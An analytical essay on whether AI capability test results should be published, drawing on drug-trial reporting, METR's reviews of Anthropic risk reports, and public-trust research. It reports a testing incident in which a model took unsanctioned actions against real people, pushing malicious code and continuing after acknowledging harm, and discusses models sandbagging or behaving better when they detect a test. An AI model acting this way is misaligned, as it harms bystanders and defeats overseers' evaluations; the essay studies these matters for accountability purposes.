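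The Pentagon took down its weapons reports in 2026 because, it said, adversaries could use AI and other tools to turn scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" (Responsible Statecraft, *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*). A person would need months to read 25 years of test reports alongside budget documents and accident records. A language model can do it quickly and cheaply, and can look for connections that no analyst would think to check.

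*AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024) made the most careful version of this argument two years earlier. Adam Klein, who had chaired the federal privacy board that reviews intelligence programmes, pointed out that a language model predicts missing text from its context, and that a document with blacked-out passages supplies that context. The size of each blacked-out area also shows roughly how long the hidden passage is. A rival government could train a model on stolen or declassified documents and ask it for the most likely contents of each passage. Most guesses would be wrong, but analysts could follow up the promising ones. Rival governments will also be able to use later, better models on documents released today.

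Klein was reasoning about what models might do, and reported no test of how well they guess redacted text. Models have improved greatly since he wrote, so the danger has presumably grown. He called it "deeply misguided" to respond with a drastic cut in transparency, because the intelligence agencies depend on public trust, and he preferred narrower measures. Before releasing documents, agencies could use language models to try to recover the redacted text. They could also hide the length of that text by replacing black boxes with short bracketed descriptions of what was removed, as two Canadian oversight bodies do. Because the public would have to trust these descriptions, he wanted the body that wrote the report to draft them and the agency only to confirm that they were safe to publish.

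By that standard the Pentagon's action was crude. Foreign governments had up to 25 years to download the reports before the links were removed, and many of the files were still on the same website on 17 August for anyone who knew the address, so the removal mostly inconvenienced Americans. The argument for withholding would be stronger for future reports, because rivals haven't had a chance to copy them.

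More broadly, the mosaic argument has no natural limit, because almost any fact could be harmful when combined with others. An official who relies on the argument doesn't have to name those other facts, so courts and legislators can't easily refute the claimed danger.

Among AI findings, elicitation techniques are probably the most dangerous to combine. One report might describe a useful way of setting up a model's tools, another how many attempts to allow, and a third which kind of task benefits most from extra computing power. A reader who put them together might get more out of a model than any single tester had, which is a fair reason to review such details across reports rather than one report at a time. Combining scores is much less harmful because it mainly produces a ranking of models by their ability at a dangerous task. The ranking would save a criminal some trial and error, though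 anyone can already try the models on sale. A thief could also use it to choose which unreleased model to steal, but could learn nearly as much from the verdicts alone.

An agency that worries a report could be dangerous in combination with public information can also test this, since it has strong language models of its own. It could give a model the draft report together with everything already public, and see whether the model produces anything dangerous that it could not produce without the report. If it does, officials have a specific reason to withhold particular passages, and can show that reason to a cleared reviewer. If it doesn't, officials would have to explain why they still wanted to withhold the report, although the test wouldn't prove the report safe, because a later model might succeed.

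Language models could make release easier too. The State Department has used one to help review more than 450,000 old diplomatic cables, easing the time pressure that leads officials to classify by default. But the department trained the model on past decisions by human reviewers, so it probably reproduces their caution as well as their judgement.

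## The argument from research scrutiny

Researchers also object to secrecy because a finding that no outsider has examined is more likely to be wrong, whereas other critics usually assume that a withheld finding is correct. Capability tests are hard to run well, and the people who run them tend to miss their own mistakes, partly because they made the choices that caused them and partly because they often have a stake in the result. Outsiders catch some of these mistakes if they can see how the testers worked. If this is true, secrecy harms even the officials cleared to read a finding, because what they read is less reliable than it could have been.

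Insiders also catch errors, including some that no outsider is in a position to notice. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and that it downgraded a verdict from its own February report. The argument depends only on outsiders catching a good share of what insiders miss.

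### How a test goes wrong

Weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a test of hacking skill on which models did badly. A couple of months later, security researchers at Google gave models of the same generation a debugger and other tools that a human specialist would use, and reran Meta's tasks. The best score on one group of tasks rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and on another from 0.24 to 0.76. The Google team could do this because Meta had published the tasks. If Meta had announced only that models did badly, outsiders might have doubted the result but could not have rerun the test.

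Outsiders who have only the commercial product are in a weaker position. Charnock and colleagues explain that the product's safeguards hide the model's full capabilities, and that usage limits may prevent testers from doing enough runs for reliable statistics. Testers who can read the model's written reasoning have a better chance of telling a refusal from a lack of ability.

A well-run test can also measure the wrong thing. Two early-2026 trials of AI help for novices in biology left very different impressions. In the trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, people answered questions at a computer, and those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in a real laboratory, where 153 novices attempted practical tasks that together stood in for work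 with viruses. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference well within what chance could produce.

The laboratory trial doesn't show that AI models are useless for lab work, because so few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the trial used models from mid-2025. But an official who had seen only the computer trial would probably conclude that the uplift is large, and one who had seen only the laboratory trial would probably conclude that there is none. Anyone can compare the two trials because both teams published their designs along with their results.

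A missing human baseline can mislead in a simpler way. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, is a set of difficult questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, which would be a failing mark in most exams, but expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, with access to the internet.

Models that notice a test are harder to evaluate because they may sandbag or behave better than they otherwise would. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic says one limitation of its safety case is that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Readers who don't know how often a model suspected a test can't tell how much to trust a reassuring result. If a developer reports results only with its safeguards on, a practice Bowen and colleagues object to, readers also can't tell what the model could do for someone who stole it.

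An honest review inside a company can miss any of these errors. A team that has always used one harness has no particular reason to think another would do better, and a team that wrote a multiple-choice test is likely to think such tests are informative.

### What the audits of developers have found

Outsiders can catch such errors only if developers disclose enough, and audits from 2025 suggest that most don't. The Future of Life Institute graded seven companies in July 2025 and found that only three reported substantive tests for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale harm. Developers' average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers disclosure about AI models generally, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the drop came from stricter criteria in the 2025 edition.

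The most detailed audit covers the companies' safety frameworks, which set out what they will test for and how they will respond to the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54%.

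These scores measure written commitments, not the quality of anyone's tests. A company might test carefully while promising little, or promise a lot and test carelessly. The standard is also severe for a young industry, as the paper acknowledges. The 54% figure is harder to dismiss because it includes only commitments that at least one AI company has already made.

The most damaging result for readers of a capability finding is that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Even with all the scores from a test, an outsider can't tell whether a model crossed a threshold if the company hasn't defined one. Some frameworks also became weaker over time, and companies didn't always publish a log of changes with reasons, so readers had trouble telling a sensible revision from a weakened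 commitment. California law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

The audit itself is a good model for reporting a test. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the team published the score, the passage it relied on and its reasoning. A company that thinks it deserved a higher score can identify the exact judgement it disputes.

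### METR's review of the August risk report

An audit of documents can find that evidence is missing, but someone has to see the evidence a developer holds to check whether it supports the developer's conclusions. METR did this twice for Anthropic in 2026, when it reviewed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Developers treat the ability to speed up AI research as dangerous because a model that helps build its successor leaves less time to check either model.

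Anthropic's February report argued that the risk from its models automating research was low. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely its questions distinguished between answers. METR's own research had shown that people are poorly calibrated on surveys like this. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do the research alone. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR revised its review to account for them.

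Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with the private one, which METR could also read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

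The public sentence was true as far as anyone knew, but a reader would take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean something like 1.5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

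Both times, the outsider accepted the developer's overall verdict but disputed some of the reasoning. Even if the shared verdicts are a sign that Anthropic's internal process works, the reasoning matters for the next model, because an early warning threshold is useful only if people know when a model has crossed it. If Anthropic had published the estimate with its uncertainty in August, any reader could have seen how close it was to two, nearly three months before METR reported it.

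### Two accounts of one incident

METR's reviews added an outsider's judgement to a developer's account. An incident in July 2026 is unusual because two organisations with different interests each published a full analysis of the same events. UK AISI was testing the hacking ability of several models that had internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

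The incident concerned a model's behavior rather than its capabilities, but it is still relevant to the scrutiny of capability findings because the same testers, methods and companies are involved in both.

On 23 October Anthropic and UK AISI published separate analyses. Both had reason to be embarrassed, since Anthropic had trained the model and UK AISI had let it reach the internet. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic counted unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, and noted that internet access was standard in UK AISI's cyber testing at the time but no longer is. If only one of them had published, readers would have wondered how much blame it had shifted to the other.

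*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the institute's account. Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so the researchers tested whether this was an honest mistake. They took the model's own summary of its progress from just before the harmful step and added evidence that the maintainer was a real bystander. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or stopped and questioned it. After about four additions, the model more often than not acknowledged, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with 16 additions, it continued attacking in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

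The institute then built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver a malicious payload to someone outside the task in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% of runs or fewer. If Anthropic had been the only party to report that its competitor's models did this too, readers would have had good reason to be wary.

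Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested. This is probably the most important thing a reader learns from having both accounts, because the answer determines whether the problem is being solved or only hidden. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often, so they would not confidently attribute the improvement to training. They also acknowledged that they knew too little about how Anthropic trains its models to be sure of the causes, whereas Anthropic knows how it trains them but has a commercial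 interest in the answer.

The published limitations affect how readers should interpret the scores. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% score may be weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet. A ranking without that detail would have been misleading, and OpenAI could fairly have complained about it.

The two analyses were not fully independent. The teams shared transcripts and discussed their findings, which can lead both groups to make the same mistake. UK AISI also used an Anthropic model, Opus 5, to run its simulations. UK AISI has been giving the transcripts to METR for a third review, which should help, although most outside researchers will still have only the published excerpts and figures.

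### The antidepressant trials

AI testing is too new to show what happens over many years when developers choose which results to publish, but medicine has a much longer record. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of its trials, including the disappointing ones. For a long time, though, it could choose which results to send to medical journals. In a 2008 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and four colleagues compared the results in FDA files with those in journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

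| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the published papers on the antidepressant trials, 48 of 51 results (94%) were positive, compared with 38 of 74 (51%) in the FDA's files. The FDA agreed with 37 of the 48 positive papers, or about 77%. The average benefit over a placebo, on a standard scale, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so publication made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were.

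Turner's team found that each of the drugs still beat a placebo, so the literature was wrong only about the size of the benefit. They couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had turned them down. But the case is unusually clear because expert reviewers had compiled a second record from the complete set of trials. Researchers could obtain those reviews, in some cases through freedom of information requests. AI has no equivalent, since no American agency receives every test a developer runs.

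AI developers face similar pressures, and selective reporting is easier for them. A drug trial takes years, and hundreds of patients know that it happened. A developer can run an automated test in an afternoon, change the prompt and run it again, and nobody outside the company would know how many versions came before the one in the model report. The bias could go in either direction, since a company may want its model to look safe to regulators and capable to customers.

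Medicine responded with two reforms. From 2005 leading journals refused to print a trial unless the researchers had publicly registered it before enrolling patients, and a 2007 law required sponsors to post the results of many American trials online, usually within a year. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large, publicly funded heart disease trials. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration began to spread, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers who have to name their main outcome in advance can't switch to a more flattering one afterwards. Registration probably accounts for only part of the fall, because other things changed over the same period and it is harder for a new treatment to improve on a good existing one.

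Reporting of antidepressant trials improved, but only partly. When Turner and others repeated the comparison in 2022 for four newer drugs, the share of negative trials that journals reported as negative had risen from about a tenth to nearly half, and the exaggeration of the drugs' benefit had roughly halved. Compliance with the 2007 law was poor for years. A 2020 study in *The Lancet* of more than 4,000 trials found that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41%, and the government had not fined anyone.

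The other reform was to release the underlying data. In 2001 a paper on Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in 275 adolescents, reported that the drug worked and was generally well tolerated. In 2015 another team published a reanalysis in the *BMJ*, using the drug company's full internal report and individual patient records viewed over a secure connection. They found that paroxetine had done no better than a placebo and had caused more harm than the original paper suggested, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Readers could not have discovered this from the 2001 paper alone.

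Developers and institutes could copy registration fairly easily. Before testing a model, they would publish a short notice naming the danger, the type of test and the threshold, and they would later have to account for every test they had registered. The notice would give an attacker very little because it would contain no results. It would also settle whether testers chose the threshold before or after they saw the scores, which McCaslin and colleagues want to know. Someone would have to decide which of a developer's many informal tests count, and medicine's experience with registration suggests that compliance would be patchy without penalties.

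### Could vetted experts do the checking?

An opponent of publication can accept all this evidence and still argue that a few trusted experts should do the checking in private, because they can see more than any published report would contain and won't pass hazardous details to attackers.

METR's work is the best support for this view. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff had access to Anthropic's benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and relevant employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling this access "unprecedented". No developer would put all of that in a public report. METR could compare the private and public versions of the August report only because Anthropic trusted it with the private one. Google, Meta and OpenAI also showed some willingness to give access when they joined Anthropic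 in a pilot earlier in the year. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. That answers some of the worry about unmarked omissions in the report, though readers have to take METR's word for what was important.

But the public knows about the gap between Anthropic's two versions because METR published its review. If METR had reported only to Anthropic, or to an official with no power to publish, the public would still have only the August wording. The same problem arose with the antidepressant trials. The FDA's reviewers were vetted experts with nearly all the information they could want, and they judged the trials well. Doctors still based prescriptions on a misleading literature because the reviewers' work wasn't reaching them.

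Private reviewers also depend on the company they review. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's October review of another part of the August report, or redact any of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions at its request. They also describe the review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal report. The terms in November were better, since METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. But Anthropic could still decline individual requests for information, and in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR took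 no payment, but it will need Anthropic's agreement to do another review. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it.

There are also very few reviewers. METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews over the eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If a competent reviewer had a 30% chance of spotting a particular error (an invented figure), three reviewers working independently would catch it about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and ten about 97%. Reviewers who share an office and documents are not independent, so three of them would do worse than 66%. Publication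 brings in people with different training and motives, including competitors who would be glad to find a mistake.

Finally, hardly anyone can repeat a private review. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. The published benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, but Bot Mutiny notes that other reasonable methods gave from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Because METR published this analysis, other researchers can argue about which choice is right. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but outsiders can do little more than accept or reject that figure. The METR team was not unanimous about the overall conclusion.

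More access for reviewers, with better vetting, would still be worth having. Charnock and colleagues would set the level of access according to the model. Being able to question the model may be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability might call for access to its internal workings and permission to retrain it. They acknowledge that this raises the risk of leaks and takes up the developer's staff time, and they point to protections that auditors in other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and logs of who opened which file. Publication lets everyone else check the work of reviewers who examined hazardous material in private.

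### What scrutiny needs to see

Researchers need more detail about the method than legislators do. To judge whether a score is too low, they need to know the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and whether performance was still rising when the budget ran out. To judge whether the test measures the threat, they need to know the type of task, the threat it represents and how the model's results compare with those of humans. They also need the results with and without safeguards, how often the model showed signs of treating a task as a test, and a list of the tests the developer ran but did not report. Little of this would help an attacker, who already knows that more attempts and better tools improve results.

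When a specific trick unlocks a dangerous ability, however, testers could publish how much it raised the model's score and share the trick itself only with cleared reviewers. Outsiders would then know that the ordinary score understated the model's ability, but not how to reproduce the higher score.

Test items are a harder case for scrutiny than they were for oversight. Google's researchers needed Meta's actual tasks to show that Meta's scores were too low, and the team that reanalysed Study 329 needed the patient records. For harmless items, it may be best to publish a sample and withhold the rest, so that later models can't train on all of them. For hazardous items and harmful outputs, a second team can rerun and regrade the test in confidence, as long as the developer doesn't choose the team and can't stop it publishing its conclusions. The *BMJ* team did much the same when it published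 its own reading of patient records that the public could not see.

The second team also needs the same model. Developers update and retire models quickly, and Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to superseded versions so that outsiders can repeat a test. Without that access, outsiders cannot replicate even a perfectly documented finding once the developer retires the model.

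## The argument from trust in regulators

Most people will never read a capability finding, even one that outside experts have checked, so they have to decide whether to believe a regulator who announces that a model is safe enough to release. Critics of the White House's withheld framework often warn that secrecy destroys public trust, and imply that publication would restore it. The evidence for that prediction is mixed, but the accountability case doesn't depend on it.

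The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2013) argues in *How to trust intelligently* that more trust is the wrong goal, because sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who don't. To be trustworthy, in her terms, someone must be reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand. A testing institute with good security researchers and no virologists could be trustworthy about hacking but not about biology.

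Trust is an attitude, so people can place it in someone who is not trustworthy. Bernard Madoff's investors trusted him for almost two decades while he took billions of dollars from them. O'Neill and Bardrick point out in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017) that more trust would not have helped, and that in many such failures one side exploits knowing more than the other. A regulator with an unpublished test result has the same advantage over the public, whether or not its officials abuse it.

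The claim that disclosure is good for trust may mean that it raises trust, which experiments can test, or that it helps people decide which regulators to trust by showing them which ones do good work. Disclosure can do the second without the first when a regulator does bad work, because publishing a careless test ought to lower trust in whoever ran it. The accountability case needs only the second claim, because it holds that the public must be able to judge officials. Officials still have some reason to care about the level of trust, since people who distrust a regulator may ignore even its correct warnings.

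### An approval that outsiders cannot check

After Axios reported on 4 August 2026 that the White House would not publish its framework, the Cato Institute argued that a hidden evaluation fails at its most basic purpose. The government's evaluation is supposed to be a second opinion on a developer's claim that its model is safe, and it reassures people only if they have grounds to believe it. Outsiders who don't know who the evaluators are or what criteria they used can't tell a sound approval from a favour to a well-connected company. Rejections are just as hard to interpret, and people could suspect a political motive when the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend two models in June.

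Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that one in five models of some kind is dangerous, and that a sound test approves 95% of the safe models and 10% of the dangerous ones. An official who is doing favours approves everything. An outsider who knew that the test was sound would put the chance that an approved model is dangerous at

(0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%.

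If she knew that the approval was a favour, she would learn nothing from it, and her estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous would stay at 20%. If she thinks a sound test and a favour equally likely, a dangerous model has a 55% chance of approval and a safe one a 97.5% chance, so her estimate falls to about 12%. That is too high if the test was sound and too low if it wasn't. She needs information about the test, which officials don't give her by repeating that the model is safe.

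A bare verdict still tells the public a little. If officials name a model and call it safe, later events can prove them wrong. If they are right often enough, people can reasonably believe them without understanding their methods, as most of us do with weather forecasters. But a forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, while a dangerous model might be on sale for years without causing a disaster, and the verdict would look correct all that time. Testers can also rely on a reputation earned from earlier, fuller reports, which UK AISI is better placed to do than CAISI.

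Cato goes too far when it concludes that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none, because it assumes that the only purpose of an evaluation is to reassure the public. The NSA might also test a model to find and fix weaknesses in government networks, which would be worth doing even if the public felt no safer.

Cato asks for only modest disclosure, however. It accepts that officials should hide details that would help someone carry out an attack, but wants them to publish the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria. It also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim could still be liable for the damage after the government approved its model. If approval did protect the company, the people harmed would have even more reason to know what the evaluators checked.

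### Experiments on openness and trust

Some of the most relevant experiments concern vaccines. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 people, in representative samples of Americans and Danes, either vague or clear information about a vaccine (*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*). Clear information about its drawbacks made people less willing to accept the vaccine but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

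A regulator deciding whether to report "no significant concerns" or an alarming score faces a similar choice, and the result suggests that frankness could increase trust. But most people would need help to understand a score on a hacking test, unlike a side effect.

Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013) got a much less encouraging result in *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency on Trust*, which tested 381 students in the Netherlands and 279 in South Korea. Some students read a government website, about air pollution in the Netherlands and identity theft in South Korea, while control groups read nothing. All the students then rated the government's competence, benevolence and honesty on that subject from 1 to 5. The table gives the average competence ratings, with the control group first.

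| What the students read | Netherlands | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| A full account of how officials made a decision | 3.38, 3.28 | 2.66, 1.73 |
| The good and bad sides of a policy | 3.22, 3.02 | 2.37, 1.97 |
| Good results of a policy | 3.15, 3.23 | 2.93, 3.23 |
| Bad results of a policy | 3.15, 3.07 | 2.93, 1.87 |

No group of Dutch readers differed significantly from its control group. In South Korea, everything except good news lowered the government's rating for competence. Ratings for honesty and benevolence did not change significantly in either country, so the students did not think better of officials for being open.

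Only 17 Korean students read about bad results, and only 19 were in the control group. Average ratings in the three Korean control groups, which had read nothing, ranged from 2.37 to 2.93, so a drop of 0.40 is unimpressive, though drops of about 1 are harder to dismiss. The experiment also does not fully match the case of AI testing, because nobody told the control groups that the government was hiding anything. It compared giving people information with giving them none, rather than with a known refusal to publish.

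*Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022), a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 436 separate estimates, found that transparency raises trust in government, but with an average effect size of only 0.13. The effect was less favourable when people got the information online and when the information was about how officials reach decisions, which fits the Korean results. Having a right to information doesn't seem to help by itself. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin found that awareness of FOIA rights was either unrelated to Americans' trust in federal agencies or slightly negatively related to it.

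The review *25 Years of Transparency Research* concludes that transparency is effective at reducing corruption and improving financial management but less effective at creating trust. If so, transparency can make a government more trustworthy without increasing citizens' trust in it.

How a regulator's mistakes affect trust also matters for AI testing, since testers often revise a finding once they give the model better tools or a bigger budget. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a new vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective. The others heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise figure. Both groups trusted the official equally at first. When they learned that the true figure was nearer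 40%, those who had heard the single figure lost more trust, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34). Admitting the uncertainty therefore reduced the loss of trust, even though the true figure fell outside the range.

*When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues) found the same kind of protection in an experiment with 800 people. Admitting uncertainty also seems to do little initial harm to trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust, and 23 of the 28 had found none individually. A regulator therefore risks little by publishing a test's margin of error and limits with the verdict.

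Exaggerating doubt, however, can reduce trust. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, replaced a clear statement that vaccines don't cause autism with one saying that a link couldn't be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which Americans who read the new version trusted the agency less, possibly because they already knew what most scientists thought. Few people have comparable knowledge of an AI model, so a regulator that overstated or understated a danger might go unnoticed unless specialists could see the evidence.

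### Polls on AI oversight

Before the events of 2026, many Americans had little confidence in either government or companies to handle AI well. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. The AI experts Pew surveyed were only slightly more confident. In another Pew survey, published that October, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. The questions differed, so the results don't show that trust rose.

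The October survey also found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats. Members of both parties knew equally little about how well the government tests models, so the gap probably reflects their feelings about the president more than their judgement of the testers. Publishing findings wouldn't remove partisan feeling, but people who wanted a better basis for their opinion would have one.

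### The reassurances about British beef

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in late 1986. The State Veterinary Service kept information about it from the public for the first half of 1987, and a later inquiry found that this made it harder to learn how far the disease had spread. In 1989 a committee of scientists led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood judged the risk to people remote, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if that judgment was wrong.

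Ministers and officials repeated the judgement for years and mostly left out the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his small daughter a beefburger on camera. The chief medical officer said that year that beef was safe to eat, and his successor repeated it in 1993, according to The Independent's *How one cow's death led to an epidemic*. The cattle epidemic was then at its peak, with nearly 37,000 cases in a year. In 1995 Stephen Churchill, aged 19, became the first person known to die of variant CJD, a human form of BSE. That December the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said there was "no conceivable risk" from beef. In March 1996 Dorrell told Parliament that exposure to BSE was the best explanation for the human cases. Variant CJD has since killed 178 people in Britain.

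A new government set up an inquiry under a senior judge, Lord Phillips. It heard 338 witnesses and reported in October 2000. The inquiry found that the previous government had not deliberately lied. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, officials had followed a policy of "sedation" to prevent panic and protect beef exports. Most also believed what they said. Phillips, quoted in The Independent, said that "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen".

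When the truth came out, the public felt betrayed by the reassurances, as the Health Foundation notes in its summary of the inquiry. The belief that beef was safe also weakened the precautions, because the people responsible for protecting consumers had heard the same reassurances. From 1989 the law banned cattle brains and spinal cords from human food, but officials played down the ban's importance for public health, and slaughterhouses did not always follow it carefully.

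Dorrell later told the BBC that he had been mistaken (*Ministers 'misled' public on BSE*, 2000). Phillips recommended that advisory committees should never water down a risk assessment for fear of alarming people. Just Food reports that John Krebs, who chaired the new Food Standards Agency, pledged that vital information on food risks would never again be withheld.

In the BSE case, officials failed by announcing a verdict with much more confidence than the evidence allowed. It is not a clear example of a government suppressing a dangerous finding, because nobody had proof before 1996 that the disease could infect people, and anyone could read Southwood's warning in his published report. The case therefore supports publishing the limits of a test alongside its result. It also shows that a caveat deep in a report is of little use if ministers contradict it on television. Nobody can know whether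 candour in 1990 would have preserved trust. It would probably have cut beef sales, much as openness about a vaccine's drawbacks reduced acceptance in the experiments by Petersen and colleagues.

### Alarming findings and weak regulators

Suppose CAISSI announced tomorrow that a model already on sale could break into most hospital networks. CAISSI has no power of its own to take a model off the market, and Trump's order disclaims any mandatory licence. An official might reasonably fear that people would conclude the government was useless and pay less attention to its next warning. The Korean students who read about bad results did think much less of the government's competence, and they thought no better of its honesty.

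If the regulator really can't act, though, the public is right to have a low opinion of its powers. Keeping the finding secret would preserve people's trust in a protection that doesn't exist, and would hide from legislators the best reason to create one. A fall in trust here is compatible with the accountability case. The more serious worry is that people will mistake a lack of power for a lack of skill. Legislators might then cut the testers' budget instead of giving someone the authority to act on their findings.

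The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents, can't make rules or order anyone to follow its advice. It publishes its findings with recommendations to particular agencies and companies, which by its own count have adopted more than 80% of them. The Transportation Secretary must respond within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to the department, which makes the department, rather than the board, accountable for inaction. An AI regulator would have a harder job, because the board begins work after a crash has happened, whereas a capability finding concerns a harm that may never occur.

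Still, testers could copy the form. In a report on the imaginary hospital finding, they could name the official who has the power to restrict the model, set a date for a public reply, and tell hospitals what to fix in the meantime. Robert Böhm, who led the study of the CDC's vaccine statement, similarly says in LISAvienna that when an authority communicates uncertainty, it should explain the overall state of the research and clearly recommend what to do.

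### Disclosure for show

O'Neill herself doubts that more disclosure is the answer. In *A Question of Trust* (2002), she argues that audits, checklists and league tables often create only the appearance of accountability. People who know that outsiders will read their reports learn to write reports that look good. A regulator could publish 60 pages on tests that a model was certain to pass, or release a document with nearly every line blacked out, as Kratsios's office did in September 2026.

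This is a bigger problem for the accountability case than the fear of looking helpless, because it threatens the claim that disclosure lets people place trust correctly. In the calculation about approvals, the outsider knew nothing about the test but was aware of her ignorance. She would be worse off if an impressive but empty report persuaded her that the test was sound, because her estimate of the danger would fall from 12% to below 3% without her learning anything that justified the change.

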